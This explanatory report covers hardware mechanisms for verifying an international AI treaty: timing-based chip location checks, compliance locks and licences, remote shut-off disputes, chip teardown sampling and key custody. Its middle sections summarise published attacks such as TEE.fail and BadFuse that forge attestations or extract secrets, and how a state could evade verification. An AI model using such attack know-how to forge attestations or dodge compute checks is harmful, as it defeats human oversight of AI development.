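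Location checks could show that registered chips have left their declared sites. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A Prover can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the signing key and answering from another computer. The check could reveal that chips have moved to another continent, but would probably miss a move to a bunker 50 kilometres from the declared data centre. A chip that stops answering may also have broken rather than been moved.

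None of these measures work on older chips, which have no lock and often no secure key to sign a reply. A register doesn't help either if it never included them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding existing hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations come to need less computing. It cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

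Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. New chips are much easier to track than existing ones, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A lock on new chips would therefore become more useful as older chips wear out or become outdated. In the first years of a treaty, however, the Verifier would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and sales records to find the older chips.

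### Who could switch the chips off

A body that issues licences for compliance-locked chips can also withhold them, so a state that accepted such chips would give that body power over its AI industry and perhaps parts of its military. China has already objected to the possibility of such control. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, as well as claims that the technology for shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches.

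A treaty could require several parties to approve any shut-off, so that no state could disable a rival's chips alone. The voting rule would be hard to agree on, because an accused state with a veto would block any shut-off of its own chips, but without a veto the other parties could combine against it. A treaty between two states would need a third party that both trust.

Baker and colleagues also suggest letting the Verifier see the licences but not refuse them. A small, known set of the Prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The Prover could keep any cluster running, but a hidden cluster would have to request licences through a channel the Verifier is watching. The Verifier could therefore detect a violation but not stop it, and verification strictly requires only detection. An enemy might still sabotage the issuing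 chips to cut off licences, so the Prover would want spares in secure storage.

This variant seems easier for rival states to accept, since neither has to trust the other with a shut-off switch. But it does not address the Chinese regulator's concern, because a chipmaker that wanted to build in a secret shut-off would not put it in the licensing system.

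## Whether the chips themselves can be trusted

A chipmaker that can hide a shut-off switch in its chips could also hide a way to falsify the records those chips sign. Certificates, counters and licences are evidence only if the chip works as its maker describes and nobody has copied its signing key.

Companies that rent protected servers face a milder version of this problem. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the TEE technology in AMD's server processors, a customer must trust that AMD left no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. The customer must also trust the company that houses the server not to attack it physically, even though the TEE shields the customer's data from software that the same company usually runs.

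A Verifier cannot take the chips' security for granted, because the Prover houses them. The Prover's government may also have influence over the firm that designs the chips, the factory that makes them or the office that issues their keys. Baker and colleagues allow for the possibility that all of these parties collude against the Verifier. Many of the computer security specialists they interviewed said this threat differs from the ones they usually study.

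### Attacks on processors already in use

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also mention a graduate student who broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module with a laptop in 2020. Some products have improved. Bypassing secure boot on an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update.

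In its annual security report, Intel (2026) states that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in Confidential Computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, and seven times as many in root-of-trust firmware. These figures come from AMD's competitor, and the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people looked for them.

Researchers have since published attacks that cost very little to carry out. The main accounts are *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on an Ethereum research forum.

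| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Chipmaker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 and under 45 minutes | Can forge Intel attestations | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access and a low-cost device | Can get at protected memory | Intel: out of scope |
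| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 | Can forge Intel attestations and extract secrets from AMD's TEE | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Control of the server's software and firmware | Can forge AMD attestations for any firmware version | AMD: no action necessary |

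All four attacks target CPUs, but TEE.fail also undermines the protection of GPUs, because NVIDIA's Confidential Computing relies on a TEE in the CPU. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, then presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. A Prover who could do the same might read the Verifier's secret questions in the weapons test, or return a signed "pass" without running the agreed program.

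The weakness behind TEE.fail comes from protecting large memories. Server processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can look for patterns. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but protected only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026.

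Intel reaffirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. The security specialist Bruce Schneier disagrees with this scope, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. AMD does sometimes go beyond its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates released in December 2025 for a different attack that requires physical access.

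Sakurai proposes checking who holds a machine. An organisation would sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and a remote user would compare that identifier with the one in the attestation. The check takes about five milliseconds and stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. But the scheme works only if attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines, and under a treaty that organisation would be the Prover. A certificate could still help show that a test ran in the jointly guarded cluster and not on the Prover's premises.

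BadFuse doesn't require opening the server. AMD designed its attestation so that a break-in through old firmware would not expose the keys used by newer versions, but Shen and Qin obtained the root secret from which the chip derives all of these keys. They could therefore produce a valid report for firmware the machine was not running. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* notes that the first step of the attack has been impossible on up-to-date firmware since 2021. That protects an owner who wants to be safe, but a Prover can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and then claim to be up to date. The attack affects only the first generation of processors with this version of AMD's TEE, but AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw in the fourth and fifth EPYC generations that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt protected data, and the Prover would normally control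 the hypervisor.

### Comparing a chip with its disclosed design

Even a chip that resists every outside attack could contain a back door from the factory. The second open problem that Baker and colleagues list for the chip layer is hardware design attestation, which means checking that a manufactured chip matches the design its maker disclosed.

The semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to investigate failures and settle patent disputes. Technicians remove the layers one at a time and image each with an electron microscope. Inspectors could compare the images with the disclosed layout to see whether the factory had changed anything. They would then have to confirm that the layout implements the disclosed design, which engineers write as code in a hardware description language.

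Inspectors could work backwards from the images to the circuit, or re-run the software that turned the code into a layout. Re-running it can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the Verifier can examine only a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered and the inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

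P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result doesn't depend on the total number of chips as long as the sample is a small fraction of the total, which makes sampling attractive for a large stock.

However, the Verifier may need to detect alteration rates below 1% when the stock is large. In a stock of four million chips, 1% is 40,000, far more than the few thousand that count as large-scale computing. If 4,000 chips (0.1%) were altered, the Verifier would need about 3,000 samples to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing them would destroy $90 million worth of chips, at $30,000 each. The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it missed half of them, 300 samples would detect a 1% rate of alteration only 78% of the time.

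Scanning is also slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of a chip, stripping each down to a different layer and scanning them all at once. This would work well for a back door present in every copy, but much less well if the Prover altered only some chips. If 1% of the chips had a change confined to one of 100 layers, and inspectors looked at one random layer in each of 300 chips, they would have about a 3% chance of seeing it. Inspectors could save time and avoid this weakness by scanning every layer of only the part of each chip that handles security, provided they also had a way to detect tampering elsewhere on the chip.

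The hardest alterations to find are small malicious circuits called hardware Trojans. Some use analog electrical effects, so they may not show up as ordinary logic. Baker and colleagues cite 2016 work by Yang and colleagues as a sign that inspectors might find even analog Trojans by stripping selected areas of a chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues survey threats from design to the factory and conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They would combine several, and reserve the most demanding for the chips on which a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could carry out the checks, with technical protections for the data that manufacturers share.

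Security research often assumes that the factory is untrustworthy and the designer is not. But if the designer added a back door, every chip would contain it and still perfectly match the disclosed design. Someone the Verifier trusts would therefore have to study the design, and chipmakers guard their designs closely. Baker and colleagues point to reports that thieves have already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, which might make disclosure less harmful than it seems.

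Scanning could also expose false specifications. A designer who understated a chip's speed would give their government extra computing power that it would not have to account for in its declarations. Inspectors could estimate the chip's speed by comparing it with known chips, or calculate it precisely by working out from the layout how many operations it performs in each clock cycle.

### Open security hardware and custody of the keys

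An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to review with equal care. The third problem is therefore to develop dedicated hardware for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper-proofing that is open to inspection and small enough for outsiders to vet thoroughly. Security specialists interviewed by Baker and colleagues often favoured a hardware security module, a region of the chip used only for security. NVIDIA's GPUs instead used a processor that also handled other tasks.

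NVIDIA's current system is difficult for outsiders to vet. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) explains that components are embedded in the GPU or come only as executable files, without readable source code. NVIDIA also added the protection to older components and kept them compatible, so data travel between the CPU and GPU along several paths with different formats, and each path gives an attacker another place to look for weaknesses.

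OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust. Caliptra's founders include AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to Ansari, the designers of FlexHEG recommend using one of the two in their guarantee processor. Open designs attract scrutiny. A specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues described a laboratory that makes 90% of its break-in attempts on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its developers are more willing to make changes. Reviewers might also prove mathematically that a small design behaves correctly, and AI may make such proofs cheaper to produce.

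But a root of trust is only one part of what a treaty needs, and a manufacturer could include an open one as a decoy while a hidden circuit controlled the chip. Inspectors would have to confirm that the root of trust is in control, which again means taking chips apart. Firmware is also hard to verify because the first piece to run during secure boot reports on itself, so a malicious version could hide its own changes. Inspectors might have to scan the memory that stores it.

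Even full openness would not determine who holds the keys. In today's trusted execution environments, Sakurai explains, the vendor certifies the attestation key and knows either the key itself or the secret from which the chip derives it. A vendor under pressure from its government could therefore sign records for chips that don't exist. It could also approve firmware that produces false reports. Baker and colleagues propose revoking any key that has been stolen or abused. Each chip's key would also need to come from a secure source, which is difficult to arrange when neither side trusts the other's factory.

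If the Verifier took over the vendor's authority over firmware, the Prover would have to fear a malicious update. Both sides could be required to sign each update, but either could then delay an urgent repair. They would also need to agree on reference hashes for the attestation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides simulate a correct startup together under Confidential Computing, so that neither has to accept the other's hashes or reveal its own private code.

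Locked chips raise the same question about the licensing body's key. Ansari notes that in the design with thousands of security blocks, each block holds public keys in memory that the factory sets permanently. This makes it hard for an owner to swap in a different key, but also for the licensing body to replace one if someone steals its private counterpart. The designers would need to include spare keys from the start.

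### Getting better designs into AI chips

The last problem Baker and colleagues identify for this layer is adoption. Commercial demand for Confidential Computing is already strong. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 18% of organisations were using it in production and another 57% were running pilots. But these customers also want fast chips delivered on schedule. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. In mid-2025 NVIDIA had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000.

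Ansari cites a timetable in which development and wide deployment of on-chip metering together take five and a half to eight years. A programme that began in January 2027 would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that this is about as long as chip manufacturing may remain concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such features.

States could replace existing chips sooner, but this would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, a count based on estimated NVIDIA shipments in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's more recent count would cost about $606 billion. The true cost would depend on the mix of chips, and owners would have replaced many of them within a few years anyway. But a hardware flaw discovered in the new chips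 could force states to pay for replacements again, because firmware updates can't repair most hardware faults.

Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly in 2025. They recommend starting with prototypes and pilot projects, then having the best available attackers test them before mass production. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a publicly backed research programme with open results. They argue that the technology would be useful outside any treaty, since chipmakers could export more widely if they could guarantee how buyers used the chips.

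Export controls could create demand for such guarantees. The American restrictions on AI chips that began in October 2022 depend on officials knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has been diverted through another country, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to find out either. Rules on AI development have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, relies on companies' own figures, as did a now-revoked American order that required companies to report large training runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that chips could report such quantities verifiably, along with a cluster's location and configuration. Domestic regulators might therefore become early users of features that a treaty would later need, although securing those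 features against a state would be much harder than securing them against a cooperative company.

### How much security is enough

Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be secure enough, though they leave open the possibility that existing features are. They see a strong case for moving verification to separate devices, such as sensors or network taps. These can be simple, both sides can vet them, and their makers don't have to trade security for speed. States could also attach some versions to chips they already own. However, separate devices are less precise, and close monitoring might require one for every chip. Baker and colleagues still expect that on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margins of error.

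A state with enough time and equipment will probably defeat any tamper-proof chip, so Ansari argues that the chips should stay in the scheme but aim only for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do. This works only if an attack leaves a trace that lasts until the inspectors arrive. BadFuse may leave one because it writes to permanent fuses inside the processor. The device used in TEE.fail sits in a memory slot and an attacker can remove it, so inspectors would need seals or cameras to show that someone had opened the server.

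A stolen key also weakens the case for random inspections, because the Prover may need to compromise only one processor. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from a single Intel server to sign false reports for other computers. If the Verifier tracked each chip's identity, the damage to compute accounting would be limited, since one processor couldn't plausibly have done the work of thousands. That tracking wouldn't protect the weapons test, where a single forged "pass" could clear a model for release. It would be safer to run that test on the jointly guarded cluster, where the Prover can't tamper with the machines, and to use the Prover's own chips mainly for records that the Verifier can compare with other evidence.

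Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify much without speculative technology. Among other things, they suggest that volunteer auditors work in physical isolation so that they can study secret material without carrying it away, an idea Baker and colleagues take up. This approach could begin while better chips are still in development, but it would need some trusted computers, such as the jointly guarded cluster, to analyse the evidence.
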